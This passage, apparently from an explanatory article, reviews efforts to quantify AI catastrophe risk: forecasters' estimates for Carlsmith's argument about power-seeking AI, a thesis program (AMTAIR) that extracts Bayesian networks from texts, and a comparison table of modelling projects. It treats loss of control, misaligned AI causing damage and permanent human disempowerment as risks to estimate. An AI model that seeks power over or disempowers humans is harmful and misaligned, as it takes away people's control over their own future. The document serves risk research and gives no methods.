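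Multiplying the group's median probabilities for the nodes doesn't reliably give its median overall risk. The product is 0.9% in 2022, three times the median overall risk, and 0.2% in 2023, a fifth of that year's median. The medians come from different people, so their product may not match anyone's opinion.

Definitions caused trouble here as well. One of the AI experts gave two complete sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategic awareness". The 2023 group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. These estimates are consistent if AGI is harder to build. The group also estimated that, if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 6% chance that humanity will lose control of it by 2200, resulting in extinction or a drastically worse future. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI gives 2.4%, which is more than twice the 1% from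 the six-premise question but covers 130 more years.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response, because he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters' numbers on such long-term questions when their arguments hadn't convinced him. He also considered the last premise, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, largely a matter of ethics. A good record of predicting elections doesn't help much with that question, so even a six-node model may need different experts for different nodes.

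### A network extracted from texts

In a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to automate MTAIR's approach. The program, AMTAIR, uses a language model to list a paper's claims and identify which claims influence others. A person can check this outline. The program then turns each claim into questions about probabilities, and the language model looks for answers in the text. The program combines the claims and probabilities into a Bayesian network that users can explore.

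AMTAIR could save a lot of work. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* roughly estimates, from team reports and the complexity of the models, that formalising one argument by hand takes 200 to 400 expert-hours. Meyer hoped to reduce weeks of work to hours. The chapter also says MTAIR gathered probabilities through structured interviews, but MTAIR's own publications don't confirm this. AMTAIR saves the labour of reading and drawing, which MTAIR had already finished.

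Meyer evaluated the program by comparing its output with networks made by hand, including MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument. Such comparisons can show whether a network is faithful to a text. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer reports that the program can miss a connection the author only implies. For example, from a sentence saying that economic pressure could undermine otherwise workable alignment methods, it might extract one claim about alignment and another about economics, with no arrow between them. Meyer leaves to future work systematic tests with misleading or contradictory texts, and the question of whether these models help groups reason better.

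Even a perfect extraction would not be a new expert judgment, and authors rarely give all the numbers a network needs. Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe if all his earlier premises hold. He said that catastrophes could also happen when those premises don't all hold, but his six estimates don't cover those cases, so someone else has to supply the numbers for them.

A sample of the thesis's file format illustrates the problem. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 20%, and catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Those numbers imply an overall catastrophe risk of 19%, but the same entry lists 5%. An interviewer could point out the conflict and ask which number the expert wanted to change, whereas a program that has only the text must pick one or leave the conflict unresolved.

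Numbers can also change when a later paper restates them. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's first premise as an 80% chance of transformative AI this century, but Carlsmith gave 65% for APS systems by 2070. The six values in its list multiply to 6.4% rather than Carlsmith's 5%. Published estimates also become outdated when their author changes their mind, as Carlsmith did within about a year.

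The same chapter also describes work by McCaslin and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to build "conditional trees". These are small networks of forecasting questions, chosen because the answers would be highly informative about a larger question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction. By the study's measure, these questions were nine times as informative as standard ones from a forecasting platform. A modeller with limited access to experts' time could use such a method to choose a few nodes worth asking about, instead of filling in every table.

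### Comparison with the 2021 map

| | 2021 map | Murray and colleagues | Good Judgment | AMTAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Most of the main arguments about AI catastrophe | One ransomware scenario for human experts, eight others for a language model | One argument about power-seeking AI | One text at a time |
| **Example of a node** | Whether intelligence near the human level is easy to improve | Whether a gang with a given AI system gets into a company's network | Whether misaligned systems do over $1 trillion of damage | Any claim the program finds |
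| **Judgments per expert** | Never fixed | 50 in each of two rounds | Six premises, an overall risk and four further forecasts | None |
| **Can events check the answers?** | Mostly not for years, if ever | Partly, with incident data | Mostly not until 2070 | No new forecasts to check |

The cyber project is the best evidence that experts will answer questions about a model one node at a time, but it had advantages that the 2021 map lacked. Ransomware attacks are frequent, so the experts could start from a baseline and judge a change from it, but nobody has a baseline for HLMI. The experts also worked with a structure the organisers had already chosen, whereas MTAIR wanted its experts to correct the arrows as well. Disagreement about quantities was greatest for the most capable AI systems, which are most like those in MTAIR's map.

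None of these projects did everything that current advice recommends. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend a structured procedure that includes calibration, for instance checking whether the truth falls inside an expert's 80% ranges about 80% of the time. They also advise modellers to report uncertainty openly, build scenarios with quantification in mind, account for dependence between steps, and update the model as evaluations and incidents provide new evidence. Eight of the paper's nine authors also worked on the cyber report, so their standards are not an outside judgment of that project. By those standards, the cyber project did well on structure and uncertainty but fell short in accounting for dependence between steps, and its team still wanted to work on calibration training.

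Touzet and colleagues accept that some risks are better suited to quantification than others. SaferAI had planned to extend its method to the risk of losing control of AI, the main subject of MTAIR's map, but it wrote in its reply to Roger that it was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.
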